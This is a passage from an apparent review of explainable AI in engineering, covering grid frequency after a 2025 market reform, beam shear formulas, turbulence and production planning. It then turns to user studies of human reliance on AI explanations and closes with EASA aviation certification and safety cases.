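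On 1 October 2025 the main European market for next-day power switched from hourly to quarter-hourly blocks. In *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations*, Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) used this change to test the mechanism without any explanation method, comparing the last three months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. Witthaut co-wrote both studies. The European grid operators' association regards 75 mHz (0.075 Hz) as the largest acceptable deviation of this predictable kind.

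| October to December | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time at least 75 mHz above 50 Hz | 2.23 hours | 0.61 hours |
| Time at least 75 mHz below 50 Hz | 3.49 hours | 1.70 hours |
| Hours containing a deviation over 75 mHz | 458 | 288 |
| Strength of hourly swings (90th percentile) | 352 mHz² | 185 mHz² |
| Strength of quarter-hourly swings (90th percentile) | 359 mHz² | 467 mHz² |

The hourly swings shrank and the quarter-hourly ones grew, as expected from the mechanism. The average deviation over an hour, which reflects longer-lasting imbalances, did not change significantly. That fits the 2021 finding that these imbalances have other causes.

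A before-and-after comparison has no control group, and Böttcher and colleagues note that the frequency improved by a comparable amount between 2017 and 2018, long before this reform. However, July to September 2025 was rather bad, with almost 8 hours beyond 75 mHz, so the improvement in autumn was probably not part of a longer trend.

The reform is good evidence for the mechanism, but engineers had already described that mechanism in 2009 and proposed quarter-hourly trading as a remedy, so the SHAP values matched existing knowledge. The more specific finding, the role of hydropower, remains untested because the comparison used only frequency measurements, with no data on types of power station. Hydropower plants can change their output quickly, so they may simply follow the trading blocks more closely than other plants.

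Retraining the trees on data from after the reform would directly test the explanation. If the model receives hourly averages, a 4 GW change from one hour to the next should now get a much smaller SHAP value, because the power no longer arrives in one jump.

One deviation remained after the reform, a dip at 22:00. Böttcher and colleagues suggest that wind turbines slow down or stop at that time to comply with night-time noise limits, which in Germany apply from 22:00 to 6:00. A model that receives the time of day but no data on noise rules could only attribute the dip to the time of day. Drewnick, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied grids in Australia and continental Europe in *Analyzing deterministic and stochastic influences on the power grid frequency dynamics*. They separated the frequency's systematic movement, called drift, from the strength of its random fluctuations, called diffusion,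 and trained models for each. According to the SHAP values, total generation and load influence the drift, while calendar features seem critical for estimating the diffusion. Here too, calendar features stand in for whatever changes with the time or date, and engineers still have to find out what that is.

Other researchers use SHAP to derive rules for operating a grid. *Explainable machine learning* (2025) applies it to the limits of stable frequency, both for the whole grid and at particular locations, and derives simple rules for making the system more secure. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis in Optimal Power Flow* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) lists further uses, including controlling solar plants and diagnosing risks on transmission lines. Operators can test such rules in a grid simulator, which is safer than waiting for a disturbance. In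 January 2019, a large hourly deviation coincided with a technical error in the control system, and the grid had to shed about 1.5 GW of load.

### A beam's strength and three design formulas

Structural engineers already have formulas for many of the quantities that a model might learn. A concrete beam without stirrups, the steel loops that hold it together across its depth, can fail suddenly along a diagonal crack. Design codes estimate the shear stress *v* at which this happens, in megapascals (MPa), from the concrete's strength *f*c, the proportion *ρ* of lengthwise steel and the beam's effective depth *d* in millimetres. Without safety factors, three of these formulas are:

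- American code ACI 318, simple formula of 2014: *v* = 0.17 √*f*c
- ACI 318, 2019: *v* = 0.66 *s* *ρ*^(1/3) √*f*c, where *s* = √(2/(1 + 0.004*d*)), but at most 1
- Eurocode 2, 2004: *v* = 0.18 *k* (100*ρf*c)^(1/3), where *k* = 1 + √(200/*d*), but at most 2

For concrete with a strength of 30 MPa and 1% steel, they give the following values.

| Depth | ACI 2014 | ACI 2019 | Eurocode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
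| 250 mm | 0.93 MPa | 0.78 MPa | 1.06 MPa |
| 500 mm | 0.93 MPa | 0.64 MPa | 0.91 MPa |
| 1,000 mm | 0.93 MPa | 0.49 MPa | 0.81 MPa |
| 2,000 mm | 0.93 MPa | 0.37 MPa | 0.74 MPa |

Suppose engineers train boosted trees on laboratory tests, and the predicted stress falls by 40% as the depth grows from 250 to 2,000 mm. This contradicts the 2014 formula, in which depth has no effect. The 40% drop is between the 53% and 30% drops that the other two formulas predict.

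The 2014 formula would be at fault here. Tests had shown that deep beams fail at lower stresses than shallow ones, and the American code added the factor *s* in 2019 to account for this. A disagreement between a model and a design code can therefore reveal a weakness in the code.

It can also come from the model. Laboratories mostly test small beams because large ones are expensive. Boosted trees return a constant value beyond the range of their training data, so if the deepest beam in the records measured 1,000 mm, the trees would predict the same stress at 2,000 mm. By the 2019 formula, the stress should fall by another quarter. A SHAP plot would accurately show the model's flat prediction there, but using it to guide design would be dangerous. The plot may also attribute the effect of steel to depth if the deep beams in the records happened to contain less steel and the model did not receive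 *ρ*.

To compare a model with a formula fairly, an engineer can apply the same explanation method to both, with the same baseline. Explaining the logarithm of the strength helps, because the formulas multiply their factors and a logarithm turns the product into a sum. The SHAP value of depth then no longer depends on the other features. With a 250 mm beam as the baseline, the SHAP value of depth at 2,000 mm is −0.75 under the 2019 formula, −0.36 under Eurocode 2 and −0.51 in the example model (the logarithms of 0.47, 0.69 and 0.60). The shape of the curve is more informative than the overall level of the predictions, since code formulas are often deliberately conservative.

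A model's agreement with a design code is weaker evidence than it may seem. Code committees fit their formulas partly to laboratory tests like those researchers use to train models, and often to the same ones. If the curves match, the model has probably learned the main trend in those tests, but the match does not independently confirm the formula. Independent confirmation would require casting and breaking new beams that differ only in depth.

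### Which structures matter in turbulence

In fluid dynamics, the equations of motion are known, but researchers still debate which parts of a turbulent flow matter most. Near a wall, such as the inside of a pipe, the flow contains many short-lived structures, including ejections and sweeps. In an ejection, fluid flowing slower than average along the wall moves away from it, and in a sweep, fluid flowing faster than average moves towards it. Both carry momentum to the wall and so increase friction.

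The average of −*uv*, called the Reynolds shear stress when multiplied by the density, measures this transport. In the classical approach, researchers mark every connected region where

|*uv*| > *H* × *u*′ × *v*′

where *u*′ and *v*′ are the typical sizes of the two fluctuations and *H* is a chosen threshold, often 1.75. They then rank the regions by how much of the total stress each one carries.

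In 2024 Cremades, Hoyas and colleagues proposed a different ranking in *Identifying regions of importance in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning*. They simulated the flow between two parallel walls and trained a U-net, a convolutional network that turns one field into another of the same size, to predict the velocity field a short time later. They then used SHAP to score each structure in the flow based on how much the prediction changes without it. The results partly agreed with earlier observations, but the most important structures were not necessarily those that carried the most Reynolds stress. They also applied the method to experimental data and suggested that it could lead to new ways to control turbulent flow.

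The two rankings could differ because a SHAP calculation needs to reduce the network's output, a whole velocity field, to one number, such as the squared error of the prediction. The following made-up velocities for two structures of equal size illustrate this.

| | *u* | *v* | −*uv* (stress) | *u*² + *v*² (energy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure A | −4 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Structure B | −2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 |

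Structure B carries more stress than structure A. But if the flow barely changes before the next snapshot, leaving out a structure causes a squared error about equal to its energy, so A, which has more energy, gets the higher score. Such a difference would follow from the definitions and would not be new physics. To rule out this explanation, researchers can compare the SHAP ranking with a ranking by energy and check whether the difference grows when the network predicts further ahead.

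Leaving out a structure also creates an artificial flow. Water and slow-moving air hardly compress, so as much fluid must enter any small region as leaves it. Replacing a structure with the average flow usually breaks this balance at the structure's edges, so the network receives a field unlike any in its training data.

The equations of motion allow a better test. Researchers can alter part of a simulated flow, restore the balance, run the simulation forward and measure how much the later flow changes. Javier Jiménez did this for two-dimensional turbulence in *Machine-aided turbulence theory* (2018), without a neural network. Vortices had the most influence on the later flow, and regions where the fluid mainly stretches had the least. The same test on a few hundred structures in a channel would show whether high SHAP scores identify the structures that influence the flow itself. This test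 requires one simulation per structure, so a trained network could still help choose which ones to test.

### Why a controller slows down

A learned controller chooses actions repeatedly, and each action changes the readings the controller receives next. Engineers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward in the long run.

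Suppose a controller sets the speed of a hot pump for the next two hours. At full speed the pump moves 10 units of water per hour, and at reduced speed it moves 6. After an hour at full speed it must stop for an hour to cool, but after an hour at reduced speed it is cool enough to run at full speed.

| First hour | Second hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| full speed: 10 | stopped: 0 | 10 |
| reduced speed: 6 | full speed: 10 | 16 |

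When the controller slows the pump, SHAP values for that action might correctly attribute it to the high temperature. However, an operator who sees unmet water demand needs to know that the controller is giving up 4 units now to gain 10 later, and a ranking of the current readings does not contain that information.

An explanation in terms of consequences can also be unfaithful, because the controller may simply have learned to slow down whenever the pump is hot. To test this, an engineer can set the time left in the shift to one hour, if that is one of the controller's inputs. A controller that takes the future into account should then choose full speed, because there is no second hour to save the pump for. The explanation also includes a prediction that the pump will be cool after an hour at reduced speed, which only a simulator, past records or a trial can check.

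In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 papers, published up to April 2025, on explanations for systems such as autonomous ferries and smart homes. They require an explanation of behaviour to include the important features, at least one reason and the steps that shaped the behaviour. They therefore exclude methods based on SHAP or LIME, which only rank features. They call a system self-explainable if it can generate such explanations while it runs. Under a somewhat generous reading of the definition, 24 of the papers qualify.

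The review grades these systems on a scale:

- Level 0: no explanation
- Level 1: an explanation exists, and someone can retrieve it
- Level 2: the system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining, and explains it
- Level 3: it adapts the explanation to different audiences
- Level 4: it also answers follow-up questions or improves its explanations
- Level 5: it can explain all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour.

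No working system exceeds level 2. In the review's table, five of the 24 reach level 2 and eleven are only concepts. The text describes the MAB-EX framework as the only concept that aims for level 4, but the table puts MAB-EX at level 3 and a different framework at level 4.

One of the level-2 systems runs in a driving simulator. It represents the traffic situation as a network of causes and effects. A separate program monitors this network and adds an explanation to the video when an event needs one, so the operator sees the reason for an action at the right moment. But a system that explains only what it detects as unusual will give no explanation for a fault it classifies as normal.

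The definition also doesn't require evidence that the stated reason is the real one. A controller that always slows hot pumps could satisfy it by citing the next hour's output instead of the heat. Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations, and none of the self-explainable systems had been tested for robustness.

### Why a plan leaves a machine idle

A production plan is also a sequence of decisions, but an optimiser usually produces all of them at once, often without a trained model. Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, studied this case at a large manufacturer with plants in Germany. Its planners must reorder jobs when a delivery is late, and every day they must fix the job order for a day three to ten days ahead, depending on the plant. The first task has an exact solver,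 which can prove that its plan is the best. For the second, the researchers expect to use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary and recombine plans and keep the better ones, but may stop before they find the best plan.

SHAP is hard to apply here because it would need a second model, trained to imitate how the optimiser scores plans, and the researchers had no data to train one. In early trials, they also concluded that the planners would need extensive training to use SHAP values.

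A more natural question is why a plan does not do something else. Suppose a machine must process two jobs. Job X takes 3 hours and is due in 5 hours. Job Y takes 2 hours and is due in 2, but a part it needs will not arrive for another hour.

| Order | X finishes | Y finishes | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | after 3 hours, on time | after 5 hours, 3 late | 3 hours |
| wait for the part, then Y, then X | after 6 hours, 1 late | after 3 hours, 1 late | 2 hours |

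The optimiser chooses the second order, and the planner sees a machine standing idle for an hour. A program can explain this choice by forcing the alternative, optimising the rest again and reporting the difference, here one extra hour of delay. It can also report when the decision would change. If the part arrives in *r* hours (up to 3), waiting causes 2*r* hours of delay, so waiting is better only if *r* is less than 1.5. A planner who knows that this supplier is often an hour late can overrule the plan with good reason. This matters because, according to Heider and colleagues, the company's databases are incomplete and the optimiser's assumptions are sometimes wrong.

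With an exact solver, engineers can fully explain why a plan leaves out an alternative. Either the alternative breaks a constraint, or the best plan that includes it is worse by a known amount. With an evolutionary algorithm, the reason may be that the search never tried the alternative, so explaining the plan includes explaining how thorough the search was.

The planners seem to want explanations. All 11 members of the team answered a 31-question survey. Six would not trust a new plan for the late-delivery task without further information, and eight would not trust one for daily planning. Ten wanted to know when the algorithm had found its plan, though eight of them only if this was close to the end of the computing time, when a longer run might find a better one. Nine rated an explanation of why the search had found no better plan as highly or very highly important. Eight wanted an explanation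 of why a plan that breaks a constraint might still be the right choice.

Eight of the 11 planners asked for a detailed description of the algorithms, although nine wanted information about the search to fit in a tooltip. The researchers had expected the planners not to want algorithmic details, and these answers don't clearly support their conclusion that the planners do not need a full account of the search. Perhaps the planners want a thorough introduction once and a short note every day. The questionnaire can't settle this, because the planners were answering questions about explanations that nobody had built yet.

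### Running the same case twice

The strongest physical test of an explanation is to run the same case twice and change only one thing. Turbulence simulations come closest to allowing this, because a computer can restore every velocity exactly and apply equations that researchers trust. The test works only for flows small and slow enough to simulate in full detail, which excludes the flow around a whole aircraft.

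Engineers can test a beam to failure only once, so they have to compare beams that are nearly alike, and the strength of concrete varies from batch to batch. The design formulas are also partly fitted to data, so when a learned curve disagrees with a formula, engineers have reason to suspect the curve but can't tell from the disagreement which of the two is right.

The link between a power surplus and grid frequency is as reliable as the laws of motion. But that link doesn't show who caused the surplus or why, which depends on traders, weather and noise rules. Operators can't disturb a continent's power supply to test what causes a surplus, so researchers have to wait for events such as the 2025 reform.

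A controller's explanation is hard to check if the machine it controls is hard to simulate. For a production plan, the check is mostly arithmetic. Anyone can recalculate the delays in the example above and confirm that waiting saves an hour, but only the supplier knows whether the part will arrive on time.

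## Whether explanations help the people who use them

An explanation can accurately describe both the model and the machine without improving an operator's decisions. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare how many mistakes people make on the same task with and without the explanation.

### Trust, reliance and performance

Task performance is how well people do the job, such as the share of defective parts they catch. Reliance is what they do with the AI's output. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call reliance appropriate when a person accepts a correct prediction or corrects a wrong one. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong prediction, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Trust is an attitude, which researchers often measure by asking people how much they trust the AI.

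People who trust an AI more usually agree with it more often, which helps only when it is right. Suppose an operator accepts 80% of a model's correct yes-or-no predictions and 40% of its wrong ones. An explanation makes the model seem more convincing, and both rates rise by 10 percentage points. The table shows how many of 100 decisions are right.

| Correct predictions out of 100 | Operator before | Operator after | Accepting every prediction |
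|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 78 | 86 | 90 |
| 50 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | 66 | 62 | 30 |

An explanation can lead an operator to accept more of a model's predictions without making the operator better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. With the most accurate model, performance still improves, but the plant would do even better without the operator. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that some reported benefits of explanations arose this way. Experiments therefore need to record what people did when the AI was wrong.

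Trust can fall as performance improves. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tried to make people think harder, for instance by delaying the AI's explanation. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

In 2021 Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested explanations on one shift of workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. They report the results in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. Each of the 56 workers had 35 minutes to judge photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Six ran out of time and two approved every board, which left 9,600 judgements from 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience.

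Every worker saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was. They randomly assigned 26 workers to also see a heatmap of the suspicious areas. Balanced accuracy, in the table below, is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected.

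| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0. Workers took about five seconds per board in both groups. With heatmaps, 19 of the 26 workers did better than the AI alone.

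The last row of the table is based on few cases, because the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. The 22 workers without heatmaps failed to overrule it 15 times out of 110, and the 26 with heatmaps failed 4 times out of 130. All the workers saw the same five errors, so the result may not hold for other kinds of error.

Most of the benefit came from the 195 boards that the AI judged correctly. On average, workers who saw only the score wrongly contradicted the AI on about 13 of these boards, while those who saw a heatmap did so on about 3. The heatmaps therefore prevented about ten mistakes per worker by reducing under-reliance on the AI, but only about half a mistake by reducing over-reliance. Telling workers how accurate the score was might have had some of the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

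### An explanation or a pointer

The heatmap may have helped simply by showing the workers where to look. The Siemens software compares each photograph with photographs of faultless boards, scores the similarity, and colours the places that differ. The heatmap explains the score, since those differences lower it, but it also marks the likely position of the defect, which helps a worker who has ten seconds to search a crowded board. That position is new information to the worker, although the researchers say that the heatmap adds none "from an AI perspective".

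The researchers expected experts to benefit by comparing the heatmap with their knowledge of the product. When they repeated the task with non-experts recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects caught by 11.3 points, similar to the factory workers' gains of 7.7 and 11.0 points. People evidently did not need to know much about circuit boards to benefit. This fits better with heatmaps showing people where to look than with experts checking the AI's reasoning.

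A third group could help settle the question. Its members would see the same score with a marker from an unrelated defect detector, which would mark a location without explaining the score. If they did as well as the heatmap group, the location alone would be enough.

The distinction hardly matters to Siemens, because the workers catch more defects either way. But it matters to anyone who expects the same benefit from SHAP values, because a high value for a coded truck counter does not show a mechanic where to look.

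### Radiologists agreed more with right and wrong predictions

The same paper reports a second experiment, in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. A neural network produced the score, and Grad-CAM produced the heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

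With heatmaps, the radiologists followed 82.1% of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 72.4% without, but overruled only 50.8% of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7%. Agreement with the AI rose by 9.7 points when it was right and by 6.9 points when it was wrong, much like the operator in the first table. Performance improved because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays.

The increase in over-reliance is uncertain because it is also based on only five wrong predictions, and the paper reports no significance test for it. Still, the second experiment does not support the paper's general claim that heatmaps help experts overrule wrong predictions. One likely reason is that a worker can compare a marked spot on a circuit board with the reference photograph, while a radiologist still has to decide whether a marked shadow is a lesion.

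### Boxes on the wrong chocolate bar

Unlike the two experiments above, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) used a simulated AI so that the researchers could choose its errors. In each of its two experiments, 30 participants, mostly students, looked at pictures of a chocolate mould with 81 bars and had five seconds to decide whether there was a small fault. Before each picture, a message stated whether the AI had found a fault. In half of the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

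The second experiment used only fractures, the hardest fault to see. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions.

| Situation | Share of trials | Experiment 1: no box / box | Experiment 2: no box / box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, correctly marked | 46.7% | 19.3 / 5.0 | 32.7 / 1.9 |
| Fault, but the box marks an intact bar | 10% | 17.2 / 27.4 | 29.3 / 54.1 |
| Fault that the AI misses | 10% | 23.3 / 25.9 | 43.1 / 50.9 |
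| No fault, and the AI reports none | 23.3% | 1.9 / 1.1 | 2.8 / 2.2 |
| No fault, but the AI reports one | 10% | 7.9 / 8.1 | 9.5 / 6.7 |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Over all trials, the boxes cut the average decision time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds in the first experiment and from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds in the second. The error rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second.

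The researchers had placed the boxes by hand, so there was no model for the boxes to explain. The boxes still helped a lot, which is strong evidence that showing people where to look is enough in this kind of task. In the first experiment, people who received only the AI's verdict made about as many errors as people with no AI at all.

The second row covers cases where the AI correctly identifies the mould as faulty but puts the box in the wrong place. Eye tracking showed that errors increased because participants searched the rest of the mould for less time and often missed the real fault. In the second experiment, they searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds with a misplaced box and 2.6 seconds without a box, and looked at the real fault in 53.6% of trials instead of 74.9%. The effects were similar but smaller in the first experiment, where search time fell from 1.2 to 0.7 seconds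 and the share of trials in which participants looked at the fault fell from 85.8% to 75.5%. Total decision times did not fall significantly, because participants also spent time looking at the marked bar.

Participants seem to have made these errors by checking the marked bar, finding it intact and concluding that the AI was wrong. Blind trust in the AI can't explain the errors, since anyone who accepted every "faulty" verdict would have been right on all of these moulds. Participants relied too much on the explanation, which led them to reject correct predictions. Müller and colleagues doubt that "over-reliance" is the right word and suggest that people may simply have been saving effort.

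The same habit helped with false alarms. In the second experiment, participants with boxes rejected them one second faster than those without, and with no more errors. But an intact bar inside a box could mean either no fault or a fault elsewhere. The two cases were equally common in the experiment, so stopping the search there would be wrong half the time.

At the error rates of the second experiment, boxes reduce the number of missed faults among correctly flagged moulds unless more than about half of the boxes are misplaced. This assumes that people would not change their behaviour as misplaced boxes became more common. Better overall results can also hide a dangerous pattern. If a heatmap always marks the wrong place for one type of crack, inspectors may miss that type much more often.

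Real inspection differs from this experiment, in which two thirds of the moulds had a fault and 30% of the AI's verdicts or boxes were wrong. Experienced inspectors who rarely see a fault might search differently.

### What reviews of many experiments found

The Siemens result is unusually favourable. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference.

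This does not prove that explanations are useless, because the analysis compares experiments that differed in many other ways and whose results varied greatly. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

Relative skill clearly affected how well people and AI performed together. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI. In one set of experiments, people working alone correctly identified 81% of bird photographs, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

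*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps on images, a setting closer to industrial inspection. Some studies found benefits, but many found no effect or harm. Heatmaps usually helped people judge an image, as inspectors do, only when the AI was right. They usually helped people judge the AI itself, for instance by predicting its output, only when it was wrong. Heatmaps may therefore help developers find a model's faults in the cases where they don't help inspectors.

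Müller reports that the choice of heatmap method had surprisingly little influence, and that automatic measures of faithfulness typically don't match the results of user studies. So a heatmap that does well in a deletion test may not be more useful to an inspector. Heatmaps often raised people's stated trust without improving their performance.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed several datasets, including one with expert dermatologists. In that dataset, adding an explanation to the AI's advice did not improve results. Collecting the human's and the AI's judgements independently and then combining them raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

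In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation, and lower among those whose explanation was meant to persuade. This analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason not to judge LLM-written maintenance notes by how convincing they sound.

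The type of explanation may matter too. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on predicting people's incomes. Examples of similar cases improved accuracy when the AI was right, while feature-based explanations tended to increase over-reliance when it was wrong.

Some of the recent evidence from industry consists of opinions, such as the machining engineers' ratings of tool-wear reports and the production planners' survey answers. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* presents two prototype screens that would show more or less detail depending on risk and uncertainty, and a plan for testing them. None of this shows whether operators or engineers would make fewer mistakes with explanations.

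### When checking is quick and errors are visible

People skip checking an AI's answer when the check takes as much effort as doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, but they did on harder ones, presumably because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to understand and when a correct answer earned more money. Task difficulty also mattered in DARPA's earlier user studies.

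An explanation must also give people information they do not already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measured this by reanalysing two earlier studies. Explanations helped people detect deceptive texts, which they find hard, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations added little to what people could see for themselves.

In the chocolate experiments, participants could see at once that a misplaced box was wrong, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Users therefore also need to know what a failed check means. An instruction such as "if the marked bar is intact, search the others" would be easy to test.

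The next table applies these conditions to explanations from earlier sections.

| Explanation | What the user can check | What the user sees if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap on a circuit board | the marked spot, against a photograph of a good board | the spot looks normal |
| "Peak at the outer-ring frequency" | the envelope spectrum and the bearing's data sheet | there is no such peak |
| "Waiting for the part saves an hour" | the arithmetic of the two plans | the delays do not add up |
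| Heatmap on a raw vibration signal | very little by eye | nothing unusual |
| SHAP value of a coded truck counter | nothing on the truck | nothing unusual |

The first three should help, although only the first has experimental support here. With the last two, an operator can only believe the explanation or ignore it.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation by revealing them in stages. A plant can run its own inspection trial this way. Workers would record their own judgement first, decide again after seeing the score, and decide once more after seeing the heatmap.

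It is hard to get enough wrong predictions to measure over-reliance. The Siemens AI was wrong on 2.5% of the boards, so a worker would have to judge 1,600 of them to see 40 errors, which takes more than two hours at five seconds each. The plant could add errors on purpose, including misplaced heatmaps, but people tend to rely less on a system that is often wrong. A trial with many added errors would therefore make over-reliance look rarer than it will be once the system is in use.

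## Explanations as evidence in certification and law

A certifier must judge a system before operators have much experience of its mistakes. Engineers usually present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People disagree about whether a safety case for a learned model needs an explanation of the model.

### The argument for explaining a system before certifying it

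EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, calls explainability a key property "that any safety-related AI-based system should possess" in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). One argument for making it a condition of approval runs as follows:

1. A certifier should approve a system only with good reason to believe that it will be safe enough in the conditions it will meet.
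2. Tests can cover only some of these conditions.
3. For the rest, the certifier needs to know how the system reaches its outputs.
4. An explanation provides this knowledge.

It follows that a certifier should not approve a system that nobody can explain.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and arithmetic supports the second. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Aviation rules call for catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, so demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

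Developers of conventional aircraft software trace their code to written requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that standards built on this approach, such as DO-178, are insufficient for AI, because developers derive the system's behaviour from data instead. Nobody can trace an individual parameter of a neural network to a specific requirement, so an explanation looks like a substitute for the missing trace.

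The third premise is too strong. Suppose a model controls a pump, and a mechanical relief valve opens at 10 bar whatever the model does. A certifier who understands the valve has good reason to believe that the pipe won't burst, without knowing anything about the model.

The fourth premise is the weakest, at least for post hoc explanations. The argument requires knowledge about untested conditions, but an attribution for the pump alarm at (1,1) gives no information about the 30% risk at (1,0), where the alarm is silent. Retraining may also change the attribution. The premise does hold for a model that a person can read in full, and for a solver's proof within its stated domain. The argument is therefore much stronger support for using readable models than for adding heatmaps to a black box.

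### Testing, limits and a backup

On the rival view, a certifier should instead rely on a clear statement of where the system may operate, tests on representative data, a monitor that detects when conditions change, and a backup. On this view, explanations only help engineers do this work well.

A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose a model fails at most once in 10,000 hours, and an independent backup misses at most 1% of those failures. Together they fail at most about once in a million hours. Engineers can support the model's rate with 30,000 hours without a failure and the backup's with 300 successful trials, while testing the combination directly would take three million hours. However, the calculation only holds if the backup's failures are independent of the model's. If both use the same vibration sensor, a loose mounting can cause both to fail.

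Tests can also share a fault with the training data, as in the bearing studies that used the same bearings for training and testing. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data will then find nothing unusual. Explanations can expose some such faults, as relevance maps did for the speech network that relied on noise below 50 Hz. The rival view is right about which evidence should count most, but engineers who never examine how the model works may not learn that their tests were too easy.

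EASA takes a position between the two. It treats learning assurance as a prerequisite and calls explainability "impractical" without it. Learning assurance is the planned work on data, training and testing that shows a model performs well on new cases. If applicants can't fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability, they may reduce the remaining risk in other ways, for example by monitoring the output and switching to a traditional backup. They may not use such measures to fill gaps in the safety assessment, the analysis of what happens when the system fails, and an explanation can't replace that assessment either.

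For now, EASA also avoids the billion-hour problem by keeping machine learning out of the most critical systems. Aviation grades software and hardware by how severe the effects of an error could be, with A as the most severe level. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, only below level B, and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D.

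### A safety case for an inspection aid

One of EASA's examples is an aid for inspecting aircraft structures with an infrared camera. The aid marks suspicious areas in the image and reports the type and severity of any damage. The inspector then decides whether the structure is sound, has only allowable damage or needs closer inspection or repair, and signs for the decision. Waller's 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list support for visual inspection and for troubleshooting as the current uses of AI in aircraft maintenance.

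The main claim in the safety case would be that inspectors find damage at least as reliably with the aid as with the approved method. This claim depends on several smaller ones.

| Claim | Main evidence | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| The aid finds cracks of a given size | trials on cracked parts that it has not seen before | signs that it relies on something other than the crack |
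| The test images represent the fleet | records of aircraft, cameras and paint | a hint that one camera or paint matters |
| The aid rejects unsuitable images | trials with blurred and unfamiliar images | very little |
| Inspectors notice the aid's mistakes | trials with inspectors, including wrong outputs | part of what the trial tests |
| Damage missed once will not become critical before the next inspection | analysis of crack growth | nothing |

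For the first claim, if the aid finds all 29 cracks in a trial, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of such cracks, because an aid with a lower rate would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. A convincing heatmap for each of the 29 cracks would not raise that 90% lower bound.

EASA suggests that the user train the aid on sample defects chosen by the aircraft manufacturer and then demonstrate that it classifies all of them correctly. Taken literally, this test is weak because a network could pass it by memorising the samples. The demonstration needs test data, which the same concept paper defines as independent of the training data.

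An explanation can help most when an inspection aid's mistakes are systematic. Airlines repeat inspections to find damage before it grows to a critical size. If each inspection misses 10% of cracks independently, two in a row miss only 1%. But if the aid can't detect cracks under a certain paint, it will miss the same cracks both times, and the combined miss rate could be close to 10%. A heatmap that highlights the paint instead of the metal could lead an engineer to suspect this. The engineer would then test painted parts and put the results, rather than the heatmap, in the safety case.

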